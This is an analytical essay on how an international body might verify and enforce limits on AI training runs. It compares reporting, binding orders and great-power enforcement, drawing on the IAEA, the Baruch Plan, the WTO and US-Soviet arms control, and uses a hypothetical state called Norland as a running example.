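The IAEA's record suggests that publication is realistic. Findlay's figures, which he calls approximate, add up to 197 written IAEA reports on seven states by 2015, of which 162 were public. All but one of the rest concerned North Korea. (An eighth state, Romania, got only an oral report.) Information about minor infractions is harder to obtain. The Safeguards Implementation Report that staff give the Board each year covers minor infractions as well as serious ones, but the agency does not release it. Findlay wants it published because he thinks its general assessments have obscured some states' poor records.

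Some evidence could be public from the start. The IAEA's analysts use an internal database that collects news reports, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes a public version for AI that would also cover patents and chip shipments. Independent researchers could build it without the consent of any state or developer. If the customs figures on Norland's chip imports were already in the database, no council could withhold them, but inspectors' own measurements would still need a rule on publication.

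Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, would go further. He has proposed that the Board treat every special report on a state as a report of non-compliance, unless the report explicitly states otherwise, and pass it automatically to the Security Council. Findlay objects that flexibility has served the agency well, and that a Director General who wanted to avoid a referral could simply "state otherwise". The second objection is stronger. An automatic rule would shift the pressure from the Board to the staff. It would also give the staff's report a legal effect of its own, so they would no longer only be recommending.

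A duty to report also doesn't help much if staff decide there is nothing to report, because the finding then never reaches any government. The head of safeguards gives the Director General a list of discrepancies every month, and most have ordinary causes such as broken equipment. Someone has to filter them, because a board that received them all would soon stop reading. Olli Heinonen, another former head of the department, told Findlay there were suspicions about South Korea at least a decade before the agency acted on them. Other former staff dispute this.

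### Do experts soften their findings?

Another objection is that experts will slant their findings when they foresee the consequences. Some evidence supports this, but it comes from an agency whose staff cannot punish anyone, which is awkward for supporters of a secretariat that only recommends.

Before 2003, the Director General used the word "non-compliance" in reports. During the dispute over Iran, the word became politically contentious because it seemed to commit the Board to involving the Security Council. The agency's lawyers advised that the Director General didn't have to use it, and later reports contained terms such as "breach", "failures to report" and "matter of concern" instead. Findlay gives several reasons why a Director General might avoid the word: the evidence may be too weak, the state may already be offering to cooperate, and a referral would mean more work for the agency,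 often without more money.

Who edits the reports has also been contentious. Mohamed ElBaradei, the Director General from 1997 to 2009, had the safeguards department send early drafts to his office, which reworked the language. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, told Findlay that ElBaradei questioned the department's recommendations but never substantially altered a report to the Board. Heinonen complained that postponing a report gave the guilty party time to fix the problem before further inspections.

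Findlay thinks that dropping the word "non-compliance" was a good decision, and that the staff should supply the facts and let the Board choose the label. The report on Syria avoided the word but concluded that a destroyed building was "very likely a nuclear reactor", and the Board still found non-compliance. This is a reasonable defence, but in the cases of Egypt and South Korea the Board adopted the Director General's milder language and did not report either state to the Security Council. Those violations may have been less serious, and two cases are too few to tell whether the wording made a difference.

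Supporters can also argue that the power to punish would make the staff more tempted to be lenient, since they would have to impose the punishment themselves. This seems plausible, though it can't be tested against the nuclear record.

An AI inspectorate could make its findings harder to soften by reporting a numerical range rather than a verdict, but an inspector could still soften them through the choice of assumptions. The estimate for Norland was 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming that training used 40% of the chips' capacity. An inspector who wanted to avoid a crisis could assume 30%, which is also defensible, and the total would fall to about 0.9 × 10^26, just under the limit, without any change to the measurements or the wording. The best protection is probably to give the other parties the power records and chip counts along with the assumption, so that their own experts can redo the calculation.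 This check would matter more if consequences were agreed in advance, as in the War on the Rocks sketch, because Norland's penalty could then depend directly on the choice between 30% and 40%.

### What a report can achieve alone

A report can change a state's behaviour even if no penalty follows. In 1981, the IAEA's Director General told the Board that his staff could no longer verify that fuel from one reactor in India and another in Pakistan was not being used in weapons. He made clear that he was not accusing either country of breaking its agreement. According to Findlay, the reports created considerable political pressure, both governments accepted additional inspection measures, and the agency's annual report for 1982 recorded that effective verification had resumed. In Egypt's case, the mere threat of a report to the Board seems to have been enough.

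These governments cared about their standing and had little to lose by fixing the problem. A state that secretly relies on a prohibited AI system for its security would have much more to lose by cooperating. Writing about Iran, Findlay concedes that no amount of skilful reporting can prevent a crisis if a state is determined to game the system.

Reports also let states use each other's intelligence. Krawec describes how the IAEA compares three streams of information: what a state declares, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including what other states volunteer. If Sundmark publishes its satellite images of Norland, other governments will see an accusation from a rival. If inspectors check the images against power records and find that they match, a small country with no satellites or AI experts can rely on their finding. But Sundmark might refuse to let the inspectors reveal how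 it got its information, and Norland could fairly complain that it can't rebut evidence it isn't allowed to see.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen without such a body. It has no inspectorate and relies on states to consult each other and share information voluntarily. Wasil and colleagues recount how the Soviet Union violated the convention by running a secret biological weapons programme until defectors exposed it.

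Finally, a government can use a report to justify its own sanctions, though it doesn't strictly need one. In 2024, the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine and imposed sanctions, although, as Wasil notes, the chemical weapons organisation had not officially investigated. An independent finding would mainly help persuade other countries to join in. This could matter more for AI than for chemical weapons, because few countries can supply advanced chips. If the inspectors' report convinced those few, Norland would struggle to build its next data centre, even if the treaty's council never held a vote. But the 71,000 chips already in the building would keep working and could complete another run of the same size every 50 days.

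## The case for technical decisions that bind

Getting Norland to switch off its chips would take an order it is obliged to obey, not just a published report. People who want technical decisions to be binding doubt that governments voting case by case would issue such an order in time, or at all.

The simplest argument for making technical decisions binding is that a violator or its friends can often block a vote. Fourteen of the 41 members can do so in the chemical weapons council, and a single member could in the proposed US-Chinese coalition. This is a particular problem for AI because the United States and China are the two states best able to break a limit on training and the most likely to insist on a veto.

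Some violations may also be irreversible. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which Norland could copy and hide. Sanctions a year later would punish Norland without getting rid of the model. Andrea Miotti, founder of the non-profit ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, adds in Persuasion that within a few years building a superintelligent system might take so few resources that monitoring becomes impossible. But these points show only that somebody must act early. Miotti himself would leave the response to governments, which could use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence.

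Deterrence bears more directly on who should decide. Suppose, with invented figures, that a secret run is worth 10 units to Norland, the penalty would take away 30, and inspectors would catch the run 60% of the time. If the penalty always follows, Norland's expected loss is 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is more than it gains by cheating. If the penalty needs a council vote that succeeds only 40% of the time, the expected loss drops to 7.2, and Norland gains more than it expects to lose. To deter Norland, the council would have to act in more than 10/18, or about 56%, of proven cases. Norland can also make a successful vote less likely after it is caught, by offering trade deals or threatening to leave the treaty. If the penalty is fixed in advance, governments bargain over it while drafting the treaty, when nobody knows who the first violator will be. A fixed penalty still deters Norland only if it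 expects other governments to carry it out.

### From interim orders to penalties

The weakest binding power is the power to issue interim orders, such as the thirty-day emergency power in the two draft AI treaties. In Norland's case, the Director-General might order the company to stop the run and preserve its records for a month. The order would bind Norland even if it had allies on the council, though those allies could block the order's renewal.

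Hardware might one day carry out such an order. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) describe modified chips that could prove to a distant regulator that they were operating legitimately, and stop working if they were not. They warn that this has significant downsides and think it may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high. They want any use of it limited to cases such as those where rapid enforcement is especially valuable, and temporarily halting a suspicious run seems to be one of those cases.

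A licensing rule is stronger than a power to order runs stopped, because the developer has to act first. The body can order a run stopped only after finding something wrong with it, whereas a developer who needs a licence must satisfy the body before starting, and any delay postpones the run.

The same rule can apply to chip sales. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a shared list of countries to which members would restrict chip exports, in effect requiring a licence from an international authority. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) instead proposes that governments agree on common rules and that each country's export agency decide on licences, based on the type and number of chips, the buyer and the intended use. This is easier for governments to accept, but an agency could favour its own country's allies.

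In 2026, a single government showed how much force a licence requirement can have. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) recounts that a US government letter required the AI company Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Miotti writes that this forced Anthropic to disable both. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July with tighter guardrails, and no council voted on either the restriction or the return.

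Chip licences are harder to police after the sale. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), export controls depend on someone being able to check who uses a chip and for what, detect resale through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power. The controls provide none of these abilities. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine methods that governments could introduce in about a year to check a chip's location, user and use, which they think could also help monitor an international agreement. Until such methods are in use, an international licence would control the first sale much better than what happens afterwards.

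A treaty can go further and specify in advance what governments must do if the verification body's staff find that a condition has been met. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would work this way. Its parties would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that had not been found compliant with an international agency's safeguards. A state that refused inspection would lose access to these chips even if no one had proved that it had cheated.

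The strongest power is to set the penalty as well. The European Commission can fine companies that break EU competition law up to 10% of their worldwide turnover, subject to review by the EU's courts. Giving officials the same power over states would be a much bigger step, since a state can refuse to pay and no outside body can seize its assets at home.

### A pause triggered by safety institutes

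*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which a technical finding would trigger a pause. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models in Britain, the United States, Japan and several other countries, would make that finding.

The institutes would set and revise a training threshold. They or other public bodies would test each model above the threshold during development, with some access to its inner workings and at intervals that the institutes approve. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and risk management. If the institutes determine that a model poses an unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use, the parties must ensure that its development pauses, without voting on the matter first.

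The abstract gives the institutes "authority to pause development", but the detailed recommendations leave the pause to governments. So if the British institute judged a British company's model too dangerous, Britain would have to stop the company. If Britain refused, it would break the treaty, and the other parties would again have to decide what to do about a violator.

Scholefield and colleagues do not define "unacceptable". They suggest that developers could have to submit safety cases, which are structured arguments that a risk stays below a stated level. They cite as a model the US nuclear regulator's goal that a reactor's chance of core damage should be less than one in 10,000 per year. Engineers can estimate that chance partly from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable data on how often an AI system escapes human control.

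The proposal also leaves the burden of proof unclear. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the duty to pause arises when they "determine" that it does. Many models would fall between these two standards, because current tests can rarely settle whether a model is too risky. The UK institute has stated that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, points out that a model can answer difficult biology questions without being able to help a novice make a weapon. Most frontier models would probably have to be paused if doubt were enough, but very few would if the institutes had to show danger. The treaty's strictness would therefore depend largely on which standard its drafters chose.

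Its independence is uncertain too. The most intrusive tests require security clearances and deep access to a model, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country, and the other institutes would have to accept its results. An American agency would then be judging America's most valuable companies. Scholefield and colleagues noted in 2025 that China had no official national institute, although five Chinese institutions together did similar work. Their outline includes no procedure for resolving disagreements between institutes or ending a pause. A joint panel deciding by majority could do both, but its foreign members would need access to models that governments want to keep from each other.

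### Certifying countries

Under jurisdictional certification, an international body judges a country's regulation, and a country that fails loses trade. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave them to regulate companies. It would check whether a state's rules meet international standards and whether the state enforces them. Scholefield and colleagues report that the proposal includes licences for training above a suggested threshold of 10^24 FLOP, and that providers of computing power could turn away unlicensed firms.

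The decisions would get their force from access to members' markets. To be certified, a state would have to ban imports from uncertified states of goods that incorporate AI, and possibly also exports of specialised chips to them. Each new member therefore makes it more expensive to stay outside. If the founders buy 5% of Norland's AI-related exports, Norland can ignore them, but if they buy 60%, it has a strong reason to pass the laws they want. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the report by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that the organisation could start with just a few major players.

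They take their models from the international bodies for civil aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. Some broader evidence also supports using trade. Scholefield and colleagues cite research by Hoffman and others, who found that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and when they contain enforcement mechanisms. The link with enforcement may exist partly because governments are readier to accept penalties for breaking rules they already intend to follow.

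Certification would deal well with a country whose laws are lax, but it would do little about a secret training run. Norland might have excellent laws that one of its companies is evading. If its army is running the data centre, the scheme doesn't apply, because Trager and his co-authors exclude military and intelligence systems. Withdrawing a certificate from a large economy would also oblige every member to give up part of its own trade, so certifiers might hesitate to fail the United States or China for something they would not forgive in Norland.

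### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, the United States proposed giving an international authority far more power over atomic energy than either draft treaty would give one over AI. Bernard Baruch, a former presidential adviser, presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. Baruch built on an earlier American study, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, and added mandatory inspections and the threat of sanctions, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

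Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) proposes an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all atomic activities potentially dangerous to world security. It would license and inspect the rest, such as research reactors. Baruch expected this to make inspection easier. If only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, seeing anyone else run one would be a clear warning. Norland's inspectors have to argue about whether its chips worked at 20% or 40% of capacity. If every data centre of that size needed an international licence, they would only have to show that the building was there.

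The treaty would fix penalties in advance for five kinds of offence, including possession of an atomic bomb, interference with the Authority and running a dangerous project without a licence. Baruch wanted punishment to be as immediate and certain as possible, with no veto to protect a violator. He argued that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate. His speech did not specify who would carry out the punishment.

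The Soviet Union objected to the loss of the veto from the start. Press reports from July 1946, preserved in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, describe an American memorandum arguing that controls would be useless if a state that had signed the treaty could veto enforcement against itself. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied that the Security Council should make all final decisions. Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that he accepted that the Council might impose sanctions, but thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection. Time's *Faces to the Sun* had reported in June that other delegates were privately calling the clause removing the veto "unrealistic".

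Gromyko also objected to the order of events. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working, whereas Moscow wanted a ban first. At the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), he called the American proposals one-sided and accused their supporters of trying to secure an atomic monopoly for one country. His objection had some merit, because the Soviet Union would have had to open itself to inspection while the United States still had the only bombs.

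On 30 December 1946, the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *Cablegram UN1072* (1946), from the Australian Delegation to the United Nations, records Gromyko's objection that the report's treatment of the veto amounted to revising the UN Charter. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could use the veto that Baruch wanted to restrict. OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947.

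Moscow would probably not have agreed even if Baruch had dropped the veto clause. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, also shows that Soviet diplomats proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies in late 1946, but within the Security Council system. The plan's failure is therefore better evidence about asking a state to accept binding powers while it is behind than about binding powers in general. An AI treaty that froze everyone's training on the same day would at least treat the leader and its rivals alike, although the leader would keep its better models.

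The Commission's report also made a more modest proposal. The Security Council's unanimity rule would not apply to the control agency's work, and no government could veto it, according to extracts in a parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand. An AI treaty could similarly protect licences and inspections from a veto while leaving sanctions to the Security Council. A great power would give up much less under this arrangement than under Baruch's version, though Gromyko would probably have rejected it too, since he wanted the whole control system inside the Council.

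### The WTO's automatic rulings

Rival powers accepted binding rulings at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the main international trade agreements. Before 1995, a panel's ruling in a trade dispute took effect only if every member agreed, so the losing state could block it. The WTO's founders reversed the rule so that a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, rejects it. This made adoption practically automatic.

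A state that loses a WTO case must change its policy to comply with WTO rules. If it doesn't, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs, and gets it unless all the members agree to refuse. Arbitrators can limit the retaliation to the value of the harm. The WTO imposes no penalties of its own, so the pressure to comply depends heavily on the size of the winner's economy. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against the United States over online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, a trivial sum for the American economy.

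The system's weak point was its Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panel rulings. It had seven members on four-year terms, and each appeal needed three of them. Its rulings took effect automatically, but appointing its members required ordinary consensus, so any government could block a candidate. The United States complained that the Appellate Body was exceeding its mandate, missing its 90-day deadline and letting members finish cases after their terms had ended. From 2017, the United States blocked every appointment. In December 2019, two of the last three members' terms expired, leaving too few members to hear new appeals. That month, WTO governments agreed to cut the Appellate Body's funding sharply to get American consent to the WTO's 2020 budget.

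This let losing states block rulings again. A panel ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, so a losing state can stall the case by appealing to a body with no members. Indonesia did so in December 2022, after losing a case to the European Union over its restrictions on nickel ore exports. The EU, China and several other WTO members have agreed on a substitute appeals procedure among themselves, but the United States has not joined it.

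An AI treaty could copy the automatic rule, so that the Director-General's finding on Norland would stand unless the whole council, or perhaps two-thirds of it, rejected it. Norland's allies could then no longer block the finding by abstaining. But the treaty would also have to protect the people who make the findings. Under the US-Chinese coalition agreement, for example, either power could stop emergency orders by leaving the Director-General's post empty, because only a Director-General can give them.

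Drafters could let a majority choose the Director-General after three months of deadlock, or keep the previous one in office until a successor arrives. They should write the second rule, on staying in office, into the treaty itself. The Appellate Body had relied on its own working procedures to let members finish their cases after their terms ended, and this became one of Washington's complaints. The treaty could also carry over last year's budget whenever governments fail to agree on a new one. A blocked vote then couldn't close the inspectorate, though a large contributor could still refuse to pay its share.

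### Sovereignty, accountability and capture

Governments will not want to take orders from international officials about a technology they consider vital to their security. They would consent to those orders by signing the treaty, but few would sign without knowing what the orders might be. The treaty could help by limiting the Director-General to halting a named run, requiring its records and sending inspectors. Even Baruch wanted as little interference as possible in national economies once the dangerous activities were under control.

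The line between dangerous and harmless activities changes over time. Baruch expected the line for atomic energy to need constant re-examination, and a limit on AI training would need it too. If staff can redraw the line permanently, they can enlarge their own mandate, so any change they make in an emergency should expire soon.

A Director-General is also not accountable to voters, and a mistaken halt could cost a company a lot of money. The usual protections are written reasons, an expiry date and an independent review, but they can work against each other. If an appeal suspends the order, Norland can appeal and keep training, and its allies have a reason to keep the review panel empty, as happened at the WTO. If the order stands during the appeal, an empty panel could leave Norland under an order that nobody can lift. An expiry date prevents this, but after thirty days the decision returns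 to a council vote, which supporters of binding decisions wanted to avoid. One compromise is to extend the order for a second, final period unless a majority of the council rejects the extension. Norland would then need a majority to end the order early, and the staff could not keep it in force indefinitely.

Capture, in which companies gain control of the body meant to regulate them, is harder to prevent. The International Civil Aviation Organization, one of the models for jurisdictional certification, has been accused of it. Flying reports that InfluenceMap, a think tank, found that the organisation's environmental committees held closed meetings and included far more industry representatives than environmental experts. The organisation responded by promising more transparency. An AI body would be at least as vulnerable to capture, because the few companies it would oversee have much of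 the expertise it needs, and many of its staff might hope to work for them later.

Capture would do more harm in a body that makes binding decisions than in an advisory secretariat, whose bad advice governments could ignore. A licensing body influenced by the leading developers could refuse to license their smaller competitors on safety grounds, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether those grounds were genuine. Rules against staff moving straight from the secretariat to a developer would reduce the temptation to please a future employer. The body could also publish every refusal with its reasons, and let independent experts with no stake in the applicant re-examine a random sample of its decisions each year.

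## The case for leaving enforcement to the major powers

Even with honest staff and the authority to issue binding orders, a verification body would have no spy satellites, chip factories or armed forces. If Norland ignored an order to halt its training run, some government would have to cut off its supplies or disable its data centre. People who would leave enforcement to the major powers therefore want the body mainly to pool information. The strongest states would check each other and everyone else, and would act against violators themselves.

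Scher and colleagues adopt much of this approach in their coalition agreement, which relies mainly on national intelligence services to find hidden projects. They argue that requiring a secretariat to run an intelligence service good enough to reassure rival governments would be unprecedented, and that states fearing superintelligence already have a strong reason to search for such projects themselves. They add that the IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea because other states had given it intelligence about undeclared plutonium production.

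Few states have the means to stop a training run. A handful of governments can withhold advanced chips or the machines that make them, and fewer still could disable a guarded data centre abroad. If the body ordered a run stopped and none of these states carried out the order, the treaty could look weaker than if the body had issued no order.

The position is less convincing on detection. Spies might find Norland's secret building, but most verification would consist of regularly counting declared chips and reading power meters. A secretariat can do that as well as an intelligence service can.

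### How Washington and Moscow inspected each other

The main precedents are the nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and let each side inspect the other.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, describe how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 missile and still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a very similar first stage. Satellite images could not reliably show which missile was inside a closed container, but an inspector at the gate could measure the container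 and sometimes look inside.

Each side also had a quota of short-notice inspections, which fell from 20 a year to 15 and then to 10. New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range weapons, allowed 18 a year. A government could use its quota without giving reasons or winning a vote, and the other side knew the maximum number it would have to accept. But INF inspectors could visit only sites on an agreed list. Norland's undeclared building would not have been on it, so neighbouring countries would have had to rely on satellites and spies.

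Disputes under the INF Treaty went to the Special Verification Commission, and those under New START went to the Bilateral Consultative Commission. In both, delegations from the two governments met in private, with no neutral chair or casting vote, so they could settle a dispute only if both governments agreed.

The last resort against a violator was to withdraw from the treaty. Either side could leave the INF Treaty on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, and New START required three months' notice. The threat of withdrawal had some force because a violator that valued the limits on its rival would lose them.

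The INF Treaty's record is mixed. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. In 2014, however, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and its commission did not resolve the dispute. The United States withdrew in 2019, which left both countries free to build the missiles the treaty had banned. New START's inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and that treaty expired in February 2026.

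Withdrawal would be a less effective sanction in an AI treaty than in the INF Treaty. If Russia built a banned missile, the United States could restore some balance by building its own. But if China trained a forbidden model and the United States responded by leaving the treaty and training another, there would be two dangerous models. Anyone who thinks a single superintelligence could kill everyone needs a sanction that stops the violator, which is why Scher and colleagues go much further than the INF Treaty did.

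The United States and China also have little practice at inspecting each other. Officials have informally discussed visiting each other's nuclear facilities, an idea the Chinese side raised first, according to Mint's *US, China discuss visits to nuclear sites as fears grow*. Washington set up the On-Site Inspection Agency in 1988 to carry out the INF inspections. For AI, both governments still lack the bureaucracy to develop and implement agreements, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

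### What the treaty counts show

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden keeps a database of arms control agreements. In April 2026, about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students spent two days using it to look for lessons for AI.

In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms from 31 agreements, dated between 1959 and 2015. A mechanism is one arrangement for checking compliance, so a single treaty can contribute several. States inspected each other in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms (95%) and in about 20 of the 38 multilateral ones (53%). Bodies created by the treaties carried out another 26% of the multilateral mechanisms, and existing outside organisations carried out the remaining 21%.

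These figures show that party-run verification is normal between two rivals and fairly common in larger groups. But teams using the same database drew different lessons for AI. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral oversight while laying the groundwork for an international inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think a multilateral AI treaty would need its own inspectorate from the start, partly because hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate. If each of 100 parties inspected all the others, there would be 9,900 inspecting relationships. The coalition agreement largely avoids this problem, because there would be only 198 if the United States and China were the only inspectors.

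*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores treaties from 0 to 100 on how demanding their verification is. The three highest scores went to treaties that the parties verified themselves: START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons (58.7), New START (56.8) and the INF Treaty (53.7). The 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which the IAEA verified, came fourth with 48.8. The score combines six features, including the number of mechanisms, the depth of access and whether inspections happen automatically. The team chose to give inspectors' independence less weight than these, which probably favors treaties verified by their own parties.

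The counts and scores describe what treaties provide for, not whether verification worked, so an inspection right that nobody used counts as much as one that exposed a violation. For example, institutional bodies carry out 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have not invoked formal challenges against violators with a great-power patron. Measuring effectiveness would require knowing how many violations each treaty missed, and states that cheat successfully don't disclose it.

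The 99 mechanisms are also not independent of one another. Many of the bilateral ones come from a few treaties between the same two countries, whose negotiators copied what they had done before. And two rivals may inspect each other simply because they can manage without a secretariat, which does not show whether a neutral inspectorate would have done better. Wan and colleagues attribute the top scores to political symmetry, since Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand strict terms. It is unclear whether Washington and Beijing are similarly matched in AI.

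How the agreements are coded also matters. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, all ten clauses in the data that forbid states from interfering with each other's satellites and other surveillance are bilateral. But Scher and colleagues point to similar language in the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is multilateral. The teams also differ on whether the data cover 31 agreements or 33.

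### Independent verification by the United States and China

Under Article X.4 of the coalition agreement, the United States and China each run their own verification effort, based on their intelligence services. The Coalition Technical Body must give both countries everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. Under Article IX, the two countries also interview AI researchers and supply auditors who work inside high-risk organisations. No other party has the same right to the raw information.

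Two separate efforts should catch more violations than one. Suppose, with invented figures, that each has a 60% chance of detecting a secret run in Norland. If their chances are independent, at least one detects it 1 − 0.4² = 84% of the time. But if each also wrongly accuses an innocent state 5% of the time, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one of them will accuse it. If the secret run is in China, only the American effort counts, so the chance of detection drops back to 60%.

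The duty to share everything causes a more serious problem when one of the two powers is cheating. Suppose a Chinese engineer tells the Technical Body about a secret Chinese data centre. Article X.2 requires the body to protect the engineer's identity, but Article X.4 forbids it to withhold anything from China. The United States would similarly worry about handing over intelligence on China, since China could learn what the United States knew and perhaps how it found out. Both powers would probably withhold their best evidence, leaving less information to pool. An exception for evidence about the recipient's own conduct would solve much of this problem.

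### From a complaint to an airstrike

Article XI describes what happens when one party suspects another. Sundmark would send its concern to Norland, the Director-General and the Executive Council. Norland would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the answer was unsatisfactory, Sundmark could ask the Council for help. The Council could then have the Technical Body gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.

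If the Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring or make Norland give up AI hardware. It can also call for sanctions or recommend what the agreement calls Protective Actions. The United States and China must both agree to any of these steps.

Article XII allows any party to the agreement to take Protective Actions if it has credible evidence that a state or other actor is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the agreement's limits, or is about to. The target does not have to be a party. Protective Actions include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware and the facilities that support it.

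Article II presumes that the target is seeking superintelligence whenever AI development breaks the training limits without the Technical Body's authorisation, so the acting state doesn't have to prove that aim. If the coalition's limit of 10^24 FLOP applied to Norland, even the lowest estimate of its run, 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP, would be 60 times the limit. Norland could still argue that its chips had only run a finished model.

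Protective Actions are supposed to be a last resort. A state should first try other measures, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, but it can skip these in an emergency. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the state may not use it to seize territory or change a regime. The state must also publish what it is targeting and when it will stop, though it can delay publication for security reasons. The action ends when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped, when the target verifiably surrenders or destroys the chips, or when the acting state decides that the threat is over.

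The other parties promise not to retaliate against a "measured" action. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards and can punish a state that acted without good reason. But if the United States bombed Norland on bad evidence, its own vote could stop the Council from finding it at fault.

### Protective Actions and the UN Charter

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from using force against each other. The Charter allows force only when the Security Council authorises it or in self-defence, which Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs". Article XII of the coalition agreement relies on Article 51 and adds that self-defence may require pre-emptive action, because superintelligence would threaten every state and could develop quickly.

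This stretches self-defence a long way. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, but training a model is not an armed attack, and Norland may not intend to attack anyone. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

The parties could not agree among themselves on a wider right to use force, because Article 103 of the UN Charter gives the Charter priority over conflicting treaties. They might argue that a state consents to strikes on its territory by joining, but lawyers disagree about whether consent given years earlier still counts if the government objects when the strike happens. That argument would not apply to a state that never joined. Article 51 also requires states to report self-defence to the Security Council immediately, and Article XII should repeat this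 requirement.

Supporters can reply that waiting for an attack makes no sense if the first one might kill everyone. That would be a strong reason to change the law if governments agreed about the danger. But the states most likely to train a forbidden model are those that don't believe it is that dangerous, and they would see a strike as ordinary aggression.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement could leave all this unstated, as similar treaties often do. They include it because they think clear threats deter better and because written conditions may limit abuse. The second reason is fairly persuasive, since powerful states sometimes use force whether or not a treaty mentions it.

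### Red lines without inspectors

A US-Chinese proposal from September 2026 includes no inspectors, as press coverage describes it. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai made their recommendations in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson wants only humans to be able to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants explicit bans on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems on its own. He also proposes a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents.

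None of the reported measures would create or empower an inspectorate, and neither government has publicly endorsed them. The measures concern how armed forces use AI, which is harder to inspect than a data centre. After a cyberattack, the victim might identify the code without learning whether an officer or a program launched it. To find out, the victim would have to rely on its own intelligence and whatever the other side said over the hotline.

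Inspectors would first need something specific to check. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn AI governance goals into checkable claims, and think practical arrangements will need more research and testing. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* goes further and argues against treating the current US-Chinese AI dialogue as an arms control negotiation.

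### If the United States or China cheats

Suppose an American company trains a model above the coalition's limit with Washington's approval. Washington could block both a finding of violation and an order to pause the run, so China would have to act alone. It could impose sanctions, restrict exports of rare earths, sabotage the data centre or resume its own training. It could also bomb the site, but attacking a nuclear power's territory would be so dangerous that the threat is hardly credible.

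Supporters reply that no other design would do better, because no secretariat or council majority could force the United States to stop either. That is true, but a finding of non-compliance could still put pressure on the United States, because American voters, investors and allies might take a report by neutral inspectors more seriously than an accusation from Beijing. So the reply justifies leaving enforcement to the major powers, but not giving them a veto over the finding.

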